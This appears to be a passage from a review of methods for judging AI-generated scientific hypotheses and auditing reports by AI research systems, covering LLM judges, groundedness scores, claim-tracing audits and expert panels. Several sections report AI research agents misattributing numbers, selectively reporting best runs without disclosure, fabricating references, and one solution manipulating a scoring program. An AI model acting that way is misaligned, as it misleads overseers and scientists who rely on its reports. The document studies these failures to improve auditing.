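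Some LLM judges do respond to the evidence in their prompt. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had LLM judges look for errors in AI-written text. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the true source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. This is a failure if the goal is to find real errors, but it is closer to the right response for a groundedness score, because the wrong document doesn't support the answer. A bad search can therefore lower the score of a sound hypothesis.

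LLM judges are worse at noticing gaps. *C2-Faith* (2026) deleted steps from the middle of chains of reasoning and asked three LLMs to score how complete the chains were. All three scored the incomplete chains too highly. However, the reference scores came not from people but from one of the same LLMs, which was shown the deleted steps.

Giving an LLM judge more literature doesn't necessarily improve its scoring. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took ideas from 600 conference papers and produced versions with substance removed, logical flaws introduced, or substance added. They counted how often a judge gave the stronger version of a pair the higher score. Averaged over four general-purpose LLMs, the figure was 54 per cent with no literature, 53 per cent with papers from the same field, and 44 per cent with up to 50 abstracts chosen for their relevance to the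 idea. Ties counted as failures, so 50 per cent isn't the right baseline for chance, but the results show no sign that relevant abstracts made the judges better at spotting missing substance.

### HypoKG: hypotheses with and without a path

Okonkwo and colleagues varied the evidence for hypotheses on a much larger scale. They combined three biochemical databases into a graph with 17,449 entities and 31,709 links, and selected 550 paths from an enzyme to a rare disease. One path, which they used for calibration, runs from the enzyme CDO1 to cyanoamino acid metabolism, then to the enzyme AGXT, and then to primary hyperoxaluria, a disease of excess oxalate. The link from AGXT to the disease is well established, but the link from CDO1 is weak.

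Three experts reviewed all 550 paths and judged none invalid, but they found a clear biological relationship at every step in only about 40 per cent. The others had at least one ambiguous step, so a hypothesis can follow its path faithfully and still have weak support.

Six LLMs each wrote one hypothesis per path under four conditions, for a total of 13,200 hypotheses. In one condition, the model received only the enzyme. In two others, it received the full path, with instructions either to build on the most meaningful step ("compress") or to weigh the strong and weak steps before writing ("interpret"). In the last, it received the enzyme and the disease but not the path between them.

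GPT-4o scored every hypothesis except its own, which Qwen3-235B scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a second set of scores. The models used a scale of 1 to 5 for each of five criteria: relevance to the assigned enzyme and disease, specificity of the mechanism, testability, novelty and evidence proportionality. Three experts later rated a sample for evidence proportionality alone.

| What the model saw | Judges' total, out of 25 | Judges' evidence proportionality | Experts' evidence proportionality |
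|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Full path, "compress" | 15.14 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Full path, "interpret" | 14.96 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| Enzyme and disease, no path | 16.68 | 2.58 | 2.11 |

Hypotheses written without the path scored 0.80 points higher on novelty, 0.46 higher on relevance and 0.45 higher on testability than those in the "compress" condition, but 0.23 lower on evidence proportionality.

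The totals partly reflect what each prompt asked for. Under the "interpret" prompt, models did not have to connect the enzyme to the disease if a stronger claim lay elsewhere on the path, but a model that left out the connection would lose marks for relevance. The prompt without the path required the connection.

Two worked examples in the rubric show that a hypothesis with weaker support can get a higher total score. One hypothesis, written without the path, stated an invented route from CDO1 to excess oxalate as fact. It scored 2 for evidence proportionality and 15 in total. Another correctly restated the textbook role of AGXT. It scored 3 for evidence proportionality but 14 in total, because it lost marks for novelty.

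Counting entity names would have been just as misleading. Okonkwo and colleagues also measured the share of relevant entities each hypothesis mentioned, which averaged 0.94 without the path and 0.69 in the "compress" condition, because a model without the path only had to mention the enzyme and the disease.

### The experts saw a much larger difference

The three experts were PhD-level collaborators of the team. For each of 55 paths, they read one hypothesis per condition, in random order and without condition labels. On average, they rated the hypothesis written with the path above the one written without it for 90.3 per cent of paths. For 50 of the 55 paths, all three flagged speculative leaps in the hypothesis written without the path. The paper gives no matching figure for hypotheses written with the path. Every hypothesis makes a leap somewhere, so it's hard to say how many of the flags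 were due to the missing path.

The experts and the judges ranked the four conditions in the same order, which the paper treats as confirmation of the automated scores. That confirmation is limited, because the only informative match is that both groups rated hypotheses without the path below those with it. The enzyme-only hypotheses were almost bound to come last, since the models weren't told which disease to write about. The judges' scores for the two path conditions differed by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The paper reports no correlation between the judges' and experts' ratings of individual hypotheses.

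The groups also disagreed about how much the path mattered. On average, hypotheses without the path scored lower than those in the "compress" condition by 0.23 points with the judges and 1.37 with the experts. The experts used more of the scale, but that explains only part of the difference. If each group's scores are rescaled so that the enzyme-only average is 0 and the "compress" average is 100, the hypotheses without the path average 82 for the judges and 45 for the experts.

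The judges' average score was higher than the experts' for hypotheses without the path (2.58 against 2.11) and lower for those with it (2.81 against 3.48). This may not mean that the judges overrated the first group and underrated the second, because their averages cover all six models and the paper doesn't report which models' hypotheses the experts read. The judges' scores varied a lot by model, so the differences could come from which models were included.

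| Model that wrote the hypotheses | Full path, "compress" | No path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.10 | 2.99 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.60 | 2.81 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.41 | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.95 | 2.09 | −0.14 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.02 | 2.60 | 0.42 |
| Experts' ratings (model not stated) | 3.48 | 2.11 | 1.37 |

If the experts read Qwen's hypotheses, the judges' scores were about right for those with the path and far too high for those without it. If they read GPT-4o's, the scores were about right for those without the path and too low for those with it. No model's gap comes close to 1.37, so the judges probably understated the difference whichever model the experts read, provided the hypotheses for each path came from a single model and the 55 paths were typical. The closest match is GPT-4o in the "interpret" condition,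 where the judge's gap was 0.99 and the experts' was 1.07.

GPT-4o's hypotheses also had a different main judge, Qwen3-235B. Without GPT-4o's hypotheses, the average gap falls from 0.23 to 0.12 for "compress" and from 0.20 to 0.04 for "interpret". Half or more of the published effect comes from this one model's hypotheses, and there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o made better use of the path or Qwen3-235B scored hypotheses without the path more strictly.

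The judges and experts may also have applied different standards. Only the judges knew whether the model had seen the path, and their instructions differed for the two cases. If the model had seen the path, the judge scored how intelligently the model used it. If the model hadn't, the judge was instructed not to penalise it for omitting the path, and an invented mechanism stated too confidently could still score 3. The experts couldn't reliably make this distinction and may have compared every hypothesis with the same path, which would lower their ratings for models that had never seen it.

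The judges' approach is fairer to the models, but a single standard is more useful to a laboratory, because a good reason for speculating doesn't make a speculative mechanism more likely to be confirmed by an experiment.

The experts could probably guess some of the conditions anyway. Models given only the enzyme tended to write about common diseases such as Alzheimer's, and those given the "interpret" prompt were told to include a separate section headed "rationale". Unless the team removed that heading, it would have revealed the condition.

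The figures for agreement between the two LLM judges are also puzzling. According to the paper, their scores for evidence proportionality differed by an average of 2.34 points, on a scale where the lowest and highest scores are only four points apart. Yet their totals for all five criteria differed by only 2.10. The 2.34 figure may be a mistake. If it is correct, a gap of 0.23 between conditions is tiny compared with the effect of changing the judge.

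### Shuffling the path

Okonkwo and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on 518 of the paths. They kept the enzyme and disease in place but shuffled the steps between them, then had the models write new hypotheses from the same prompts. The shuffled path contained the same names, so a model that only picked out familiar names should have done as well as it did with the original.

In the "compress" condition, average evidence proportionality fell from 2.805 to 2.012. In the "interpret" condition, it fell from 2.725 to 2.133. Novelty hardly changed, going from 2.788 to 2.776 in "compress" and from 2.654 to 2.759 in "interpret". The paper describes these as averages for all models, but they match the averages for the five models other than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's evidence proportionality scores fell by a similar amount, about 0.7 in each condition.

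The drop of 0.79 is more than three times the gap between scores with and without the path. The same five models averaged 2.69 with no path, so a scrambled path seems to have been worse than none, although the comparison is rough because the judges applied separate standards.

The effect also varied by model. In the "compress" condition, Qwen3-235B's score fell by 1.11 and BioMistral-7B's fell by 0.20. In the "interpret" condition, BioMistral's fell by only 0.02. BioMistral had gained little from the original path, so it makes sense that scrambling the path had little effect. This pattern is good evidence that the stronger models used the order of the steps.

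The result is less clear evidence about the judges, because the paper doesn't specify whether the path in their prompt was the original or the shuffled version. If they saw the original, a model that followed its shuffled path would have appeared to ignore the evidence. If they saw the shuffled version, they may have marked hypotheses down because the path made no sense. Keeping each hypothesis fixed and changing only the judge's copy of the path would separate these explanations.

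Shuffling also lowered scores on criteria other than evidence proportionality. In the "compress" condition, the total fell by 1.29 points, of which evidence proportionality accounts for 0.79 and novelty for 0.01. The remaining drop of about 0.5 must have come from relevance, mechanism and testability. Some of the drop in evidence proportionality could therefore be a side effect of the hypotheses getting worse in other ways. The experts didn't rate any hypotheses from shuffled paths, so it is unknown whether their ratings would have fallen as much.

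### HypER: faithful to the wrong papers

*HypER* is a small language model trained to follow chains of medical papers. Each paper in a valid chain cites the one before it, and a larger LLM has labeled the later paper as building on or inspired by the earlier one's findings. HypER uses the chain to generate an explanation of how the research developed and a new hypothesis.

The developers corrupted some chains in two ways. For "easy" corrupted chains, they replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the intermediate papers with irrelevant ones from the same year. For "hard" ones, they broke the chain partway and continued it with papers that made sense together but were unrelated to the original topic. They used AlignScore, which matches each sentence with its best-fitting passage, to measure how well the model's explanation agreed with the chain it had read. The base model is the same model before the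 special training.

| Type of chain | HypER | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.327 | 0.305 |
| Easy corrupted | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| Hard corrupted | 0.324 | 0.269 |

HypER's score was slightly higher on the easy corrupted chains than on the valid ones. With 30 valid chains and 70 easy corrupted ones, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the corruption may not have raised the score. But there is no sign of the drop we would expect if the score measured how good the evidence was. The paper presents the difference between HypER and the base model on valid chains as an improvement in grounding, but that difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

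AlignScore arguably worked as intended, because an explanation can be faithful to an irrelevant source. The paper suggests that HypER found the coherent parts of the corrupted chains and relied on those. That is possible, but AlignScore gives a sentence the same credit whether it matches a valid paper or one the developers inserted. Scoring the explanations separately against the valid and inserted papers would test whether HypER did this.

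Length could also have raised the corrupted chains' scores. In the full dataset, easy corrupted chains averaged 12.5 papers and valid ones 9.0, and a longer input gives each sentence more chances of a good match. However, the base model's score didn't rise on the easy corrupted chains, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The developers reported only one average for all replacement levels from 10 to 50 per cent, so readers can't tell whether the score changed steadily as more papers were replaced.

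Rewording alone can also change AlignScore. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning and found large drops in AlignScore on legal documents. AlignScore was more stable on the other material, but still less robust than other measures overall. Small differences between scores on long inputs, like those for HypER, could therefore come from wording.

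Chaganti found the same problem in briefs that cite sources. In one setting, 58 per cent of the claims passed a check against their cited sources, but the system found only 40 per cent of the papers that the briefs should have cited. Chaganti recommends reporting the two figures together, so that a system can't look reliable by accurately describing the wrong papers. But the list of papers a brief should cite comes from the reference list of a real paper, and a new hypothesis has no such list.

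Another option is to check the chain before scoring the hypothesis. HypER could tell valid from corrupted chains with about 85 per cent accuracy, but only about 30 per cent of the papers it named as irrelevant were correctly identified. It was also trained on the same kinds of corruption, so it might do worse on the mistakes in a real literature search. The chains labelled valid were only approximately so, because an LLM had chosen the papers. On 51 pairs of papers, the LLM's relevance ratings had a kappa of 0.46 with the majority view of three experts, who agreed with one another at only 0.37.

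The expert study of HypER's hypotheses doesn't show whether AlignScore was accurate, because none of the study's four ratings measured groundedness. Ten medical and scientific experts rated 15 hypotheses, five from each type of chain, and at least three experts rated each hypothesis. The average ratings were 4.22 out of 5 for feasibility, 3.88 for clarity, 3.69 for impact and 3.21 for originality. The developers also compared the experts' ratings with an LLM judge's and found rank correlations of 0.51 for impact and 0.18 for originality. The previous section gives the correlations for clarity and feasibility.

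A high feasibility rating is a poor guide to the evidence behind a hypothesis. HypER generated one hypothesis from a corrupted chain of papers that began with Crohn's disease and ended with influenza in mice. The hypothesis was that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in people with Crohn's disease. An expert rated it 5 out of 5 for feasibility, but one comment was that the explanation drew on only some of the papers, and another was the objection that the idea mixed two different diseases.

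The experts answered one question close to groundedness, rating whether each explanation followed from the model's analysis of the papers. They were instructed to watch for outside knowledge, and their ratings averaged 3.47. The paper doesn't compare these ratings with AlignScore or report them separately for valid and corrupted chains.

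## Audits of finished work by AI research systems

Some AI systems test their own hypotheses by writing code and running experiments, then produce a finished report. An audit traces the claims in such a report back to the papers, code and results behind them. Suppose a system proposes the gout-drug hypothesis, analyses an existing dataset on kidney cells, and reports that the drug reduced collagen, the main protein in scar tissue, by 12.4 per cent. An auditor has to check that the cited papers support what the system attributes to them, that the system ran the analysis it describes, and that the 12.4 per cent figure came from that analysis.

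Unlike the annotators in the StatefulDiscovery study, an auditor may have to find the evidence among thousands of files, and the system may not have kept all of them.

### Tracing claims to papers, code and results

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four AI research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST. Each had worked on three computing problems: memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. An LLM extracted the main claims from each system's reports, and a keyword search gathered files that might support them. The LLM then judged the files' support for each claim and had to quote the passages it relied on. A program checked that the quotations were real, recalculated the numbers, and did not count a report's own assertion as support for itself.

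The audit checked whether statements about earlier research matched their sources, whether descriptions of the method matched the code that ran, and whether conclusions followed from completed experiments. It rated each of these links "supported", "drifted" (a confirmed mismatch) or "unverifiable" (too little evidence to decide). Some claims needed more than one link, so the 706 records cover fewer than 706 claims. Hypotheses and plans didn't count as claims, so the link to earlier research is the part of the audit most relevant to hypotheses.

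The main measure, the claim drift rate, counts both drifted and unverifiable records. XCIENTIST's rate was between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent, depending on the problem and the link, and it was lower than every rival's in all nine comparisons. But only 17 of the 706 records were confirmed mismatches, while 198 were unverifiable. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the rate therefore mostly measured how easily an auditor could find the evidence. They had designed XCIENTIST to keep that evidence.

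They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable records. It classed 135 as supported and 35 as drifted, and left 28 unresolved. Treating an unverifiable record as false would therefore have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

| System | Records | Drifted or unverifiable at first | Drifted or unverifiable after wider search | Drifted after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
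| XCIENTIST | 362 | 8.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 51.4% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 64.0% | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 47.5% | 24.6% | 18.9% |

XCIENTIST stayed well ahead, but its developers ran the audit. AI-Scientist-v2 went from the lowest rate among the other systems to the highest, so ranking them by the first search alone would have been misleading.

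### What human reviewers changed

Human reviewers examined 20 of the records and kept the automated label for 14, or 70 per cent. They upheld all five "supported" labels, four of the five "drifted" labels and five of the ten "unverifiable" ones. They changed the other six to "supported". For five of those six, they had recovered missing run records or results, so the disagreement was about what evidence was available, not how to interpret it.

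In the sixth case, the automated audit and the human reviewer differed over the meaning of a sentence. The sentence, in EvoScientist's report on traffic forecasting, cited several earlier studies together as the motivation for two design features, learning how different locations affect each other and treating different forecast lengths explicitly. EvoScientist's notes on the studies supported modelling space and time, but listed work on missing data as a future extension. The audit treated the sentence as including that future work in the current design's motivation, and labelled the claim "drifted". The reviewer read the sentence as a general statement of what had motivated the design, which didn't attribute every feature to every study or imply that anyone had already tested missing data, and changed the label to "supported".

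This is an example of underrating, because the evidence was already sufficient. Scientists often cite several papers for one sentence when each supports only part of it. The three papers on enzyme E motivate the gout-drug hypothesis in this way, and a checker that required each paper to support the whole sentence would reject a normal citation. The change also affects the results, because this seems to have been EvoScientist's only confirmed mismatch in the first audit.

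Some of the labels that the reviewers upheld mark mismatches of very different seriousness. AI-Scientist-v2 reported that a training technique helped on one heat problem and harmed performance on two others, when its results showed the reverse. XCIENTIST reported improvements of 1.06 to 1.75 per cent that should have been 1.05 to 1.76 per cent. Each counts as one drifted record, although only the first would mislead a reader.

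The reviewers also kept the "unverifiable" label for a claim that earlier studies had never run a particular test. The audit used only the studies' abstracts, and an abstract that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the study didn't run it. Claims that a hypothesis is new are hard to verify for the same reason.

The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure agreement between independent raters. The reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit didn't have, and Wang and colleagues don't describe them as blind to the automated labels. The review is also a poor test for overrating, because the reviewers checked only five of the 491 records that the first audit passed. Even if those five had been a random sample, finding no errors in them would be compatible with an error rate as high as 45 per cent.

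### Why a number can be in the files and still be wrong

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows why an auditor can't check a number in a report just by searching for it in the system's files. The study covered 135 papers that nine AI agents had written about open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An LLM judge had already failed 114 of them on research integrity, mostly because the text didn't match the work. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

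The files behind a paper written by an AI research system contain thousands of numbers, and the same value can appear for many different quantities. In one paper, the error reported for the agent's method was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the result reported for the new method belonged to the baseline it was meant to beat. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of numbers in real claims to make them wrong, about 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

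Their checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching result:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the result's label and file path. C ∩ E is the set of words they share, C ∪ E is the set of words in either, and the bars denote the number of words in a set. In the invented example, C is "drug, reduced, mean, kidney, collagen", and the files contain 12.4 with the label "drug, kidney, collagen, mean, run". The sets share four of six distinct words, so s is 4 / (√6 × √5), or 0.73.

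A number passes if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten nearby decoy numbers, such as 12.2 and 12.6. The decoys guard against chance matches in files full of similar numbers with similar labels.

The checker can still accept a number that measures a related but wrong quantity. If 12.4 were the standard deviation instead of the mean, and the label contained "std" in place of "mean", s would fall only to 0.51, far above the threshold. The wrong number would then pass unless a decoy scored at least as well.

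### Accuracy against blinded labels

Two of the researchers labelled numbers from the papers without seeing the checker's verdicts. One labelled all 256, and the other independently labelled 48 of them. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 211 results remained. The checker had certified 85 of these, of which 78 (92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 84 to 97) were traceable to the right source.

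The checker reaches this accuracy by certifying only about 23 per cent of the results in a typical paper. In a sample held out from development, 19 of the 31 results it didn't certify were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore advise sending uncertified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false.

Claude Opus 5.5, an LLM given the same evidence as the human labellers, made the opposite kind of error from the checker. It recognised 95 per cent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted seven. On the results that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable, so combining the two looks promising.

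The human labels have some weaknesses. Kappa between the two labellers was 0.75, rising to 0.89 after the first labeller revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, kappa with the original labels was only 0.56, and every change was towards "wrong source". The checker's true accuracy may therefore be slightly lower than 92 per cent. The labellers could not see the checker's verdict and could consult any file, but the form showed them the three best matches from the checker's own search.

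A bigger problem is that the number of matches doesn't support the paper's main conclusion, that agents usually misattribute real numbers instead of inventing them. Of the 53 untraceable numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the files, but an invented number could also match something by chance. If all 53 were invented and matched as often as the altered numbers did, about 47 would still appear in the files. The individual cases are better evidence, because an invented number is less likely to match a standard deviation of the right kind of quantity by chance than to match an unrelated timer.

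In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five AI research systems, including their own, and re-ran the code to check the reported scores where this was practical. Scores in seven of 12 AI-Scientist-v2 papers failed this check. In four of the seven, the program that wrote the paper had taken a score from the wrong experiment. One of these papers reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment that tested the effect of removing part of the method, but its final solution had scored 22.79.

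Human reviewers checked every failure on three of that audit's four tests, and a sample of verdicts on the fourth. Reviewing failures can reveal false alarms but not missed errors, and the audit missed at least one. It used the majority of five LLM verdicts to decide whether code had broken the rules of its task, and it passed a solution that manipulated the scoring program because only two of the five verdicts flagged it.

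An audit that samples only the most prominent numbers can also misrepresent the whole paper. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the LLM judge gave papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly equal integrity scores, at 93 and 92 per cent, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of Opus's numbers and 63 per cent of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because some of Opus's uncertified numbers were traceable.

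### References that exist but don't support the claim

Citations can go wrong in a similar way. Meng and colleagues looked up every reference in academic databases and found that 42 of the 201 in papers by one system, DeepScientist, didn't exist. Their own system had no invented references among 337, because it took them from a database. Checking that a cited paper exists is much easier than checking that it supports the sentence citing it.

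*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* (Spencer, 2026) provides evidence on both problems from a single system. The system's LLM first identified 19 mental states and traits, such as boredom and crew cohesion, in the logs of simulated Mars missions. It then read tens of thousands of abstracts to find which of the 19 had been studied in realistic conditions, linked to brain activity, measured with wearable sensors or used in a brain–computer interface.

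A program compared the title of each paper the LLM cited with the titles it had received, allowing for small differences in wording. It flagged 3.6 per cent of the citations as having no match. As Spencer points out, this method can't detect when the LLM misdescribes a real paper. If the LLM cited the liver-cell study as proof that the gout drug works in kidney cells, the title would still match.

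To test the descriptions, two people labelled 200 abstracts without seeing the LLM's labels. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.82 to 0.95 across the four questions) but much less with the LLM at first (kappa 0.56). So the LLM often misjudged what an abstract showed, even though nearly all its citations matched real titles. A low rate of invented references is therefore weak evidence that a literature review is accurate.

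Kappa rose to 0.74 after Spencer revised the prompt. But Spencer made the revisions in response to disagreements in the human-labelled sample, and continued until agreement passed a set threshold. The final figure appears to come from the same 200 abstracts, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

### A reproducible checker that disagreed with its raters

Some developers check text with fixed rules instead of LLM judges. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this approach on explanations of credit-card recommendations. A program calculates the best cards for a person's spending, and an LLM explains the choice. For each claim, the LLM lists the evidence records, names and numbers it used. VERITYGATE checks that the records exist, the names are allowed, each number exactly matches an allowed one, and the claim cites the right type of record.

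Three raters with computer science backgrounds judged 25 claims without knowing VERITYGATE's verdicts. VERITYGATE had passed ten of the claims and rejected 15 for their records, names or numbers. The raters decided whether each claim used only names and numbers from the evidence. One claim had no usable majority. On the other 24, the majority agreed with VERITYGATE 12 times, for a kappa of 0.02, almost exactly chance.

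The raters unanimously accepted four claims that VERITYGATE had rejected mainly because of formatting. The program treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. The raters also unanimously rejected one claim that VERITYGATE had passed. The claim mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't in the evidence, but the LLM had left its lists of names and numbers empty, so the program had nothing to check.

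Gupta argues that the results support mechanical checking, because the raters also disagreed with each other, while the program gives the same verdict every time. Reproducibility is useful because anyone can trace the formatting errors to one rule and correct it. But a reproducible program can still be wrong, as can the consistent LLM judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

The low kappa probably arose because the raters read the sentences while the program read only the lists. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain it, since their kappa with one another was 0.48, far higher than the majority's 0.02 with VERITYGATE. If the raters had made random mistakes, taking the majority should have removed some of them and brought the result closer to the program's verdicts. Instead, the majority's kappa with VERITYGATE was lower than one rater's, which was 0.30.

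Gupta attributes most of the gap to the five unanimous disagreements, but there were 12 disagreements in total. Correcting all five would raise agreement to 17 out of 24, or 71 per cent, close to the 74 per cent average between pairs of raters. But the sample is small, so the original 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 31 to 69 per cent.

In a second study, the raters judged 25 claims that VERITYGATE had rejected for citing the wrong type of record, and the majority agreed with 22 of the rejections. This is better support for that rule, but the sample contained only rejected claims, so the study couldn't show whether VERITYGATE passes bad claims.

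These texts describe the output of a calculation, so they are much simpler than hypotheses. A list of allowed names and numbers can't show whether a hypothesis's reasoning is sound, but the same errors occur when checking its factual premises. Exact matching, like KnowHD's keyword search, has trouble with an enzyme's older name. And if a program checks only the evidence that a model lists, anything the model leaves out goes unchecked.

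### Real results that overstate the improvement

A report can also mislead even when every number in it is traceable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated the results.

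According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the models did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation removed the effect of selection the task didn't allow.

Choosing the best of several runs can make a method appear to improve when it has not. If the scores of ten runs of the same method differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A checker that traces numbers to their source would approve the best score, because it did come from the run, dataset and method that the report names.

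An auditor needs a record of every run, including the discarded ones, to detect selective reporting. The LLM judge of the 135 papers had access to the agents' working files and applied criteria for selective reporting, but it recorded a failure on only 5 per cent of them. Either selective reporting was rare in those papers, or the judge often missed it.

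## Expert panels that judge whole research ideas

Some studies ask experts to judge a whole research idea, including how new it is, how likely it is to be true and whether the planned experiments could test it. The researchers then compare automated judges with the experts. These judgments cover more than evidential support. The kidney specialist might think the gout-drug hypothesis likely because she has heard of an unpublished result, or unsound because the planned trial is too short. Neither opinion would show how well the three papers support the hypothesis. These studies are still relevant to groundedness scores because developers often use one LLM judge for both kinds of judgment, as in *HypoKG*, and because the expert panels are much larger.

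### Blind reviews of human and AI ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Of these, 49 wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. An AI agent wrote thousands of ideas on the same topics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked them. In 298 reviews, the reviewers rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated the AI ideas higher for novelty, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

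The LLMs did badly as judges. Si and colleagues had chosen Claude to rank the ideas because, given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. They then tested several LLM judges on the ideas with the highest and lowest review scores. Claude sorted 53.3 per cent correctly, and the other judges 43.3 to 51.7 per cent. When the researchers split the human reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time.

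All the judges' percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60, so the test probably used 60 ideas. If so, Claude got 32 right, two more than expected by chance, and its true accuracy could be from about 41 to 65 per cent. The test shows that the judges were unreliable, but not that they were worse than the reviewers.

A second comparison counts against Claude's ranking. The study's first author chose 49 ideas from the same pool, and only 17 of them were among Claude's top 49. Blinded reviewers gave the author's selection an overall score of 5.34 and Claude's 4.85, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

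More recent judges seem to do better on the same material. The judges in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reached a rank correlation of 0.39 with the experts' novelty ratings on 98 of the ideas. However, the developers had used those ideas to choose the judges' settings, so the correlation on new ideas could be lower. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested another novelty judge on the same 98 ideas. It compared the judge with averaged expert scores, which, according to the paper, may have slightly favoured the judge.

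### The same ideas after researchers tried them

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. They randomly assigned the ideas within each researcher's preferred topics, giving 19 people a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper about the results. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

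| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Between the first and second reviews, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers may have been harsher the second time because finished experiments expose more weaknesses. But that should have affected both groups, and the human ideas dropped only on the overall score.

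Even blinded experts therefore predicted poorly which ideas would work, and scores given before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. An automated judge that copied the first panel perfectly would have rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher for effectiveness, a preference the experiments did not support. In *HindSight*, too, ideas that an LLM judge rated as more novel tended to have less impact later. Experts are more reliable when they judge whether a paper supports a claim.

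### Ratings from 5,259 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, ran a far larger study, mostly in biology and medicine. They used an LLM to extract the scientific puzzle and background from each of 121,640 preprints, then discarded extracts that came too close to the preprint authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six LLMs proposed hypotheses from the remaining extracts. The preprints' authors rated five hypotheses each, on scales from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's willingness to pursue the idea. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

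The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses. Everyone received the same information, so comparisons between hypotheses are still useful, but blinded raters might have given higher or lower scores throughout. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses but did not rate them lower on the other three scales. This could be a reaction to the AI label, or these scientists may already have had enough projects.

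The raters had written the preprint, so they also usually knew how their own study had turned out, information that was unavailable to an automated judge. They rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable, which could reflect either that knowledge or attachment to their own ideas.

Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same instructions and scales as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any scale, so they explained at most about 12 per cent of the variation. The judges agreed most with the scientists on how likely an idea was to be true. The best judge could search the web, but some of the gap may still come from what only the authors knew.

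The LLM ratings also bunched in the upper-middle part of the scale, while the scientists gave weak hypotheses very low marks. When the researchers encouraged the LLMs to use extreme scores, the standard deviation of their ratings rose by only 0.33 points. The judge with web search gave a higher score to the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel only 43 per cent of the time, probably because it often gave both hypotheses the same score. LLM judges did better, at 53 to 61 per cent, when they compared two hypotheses directly, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

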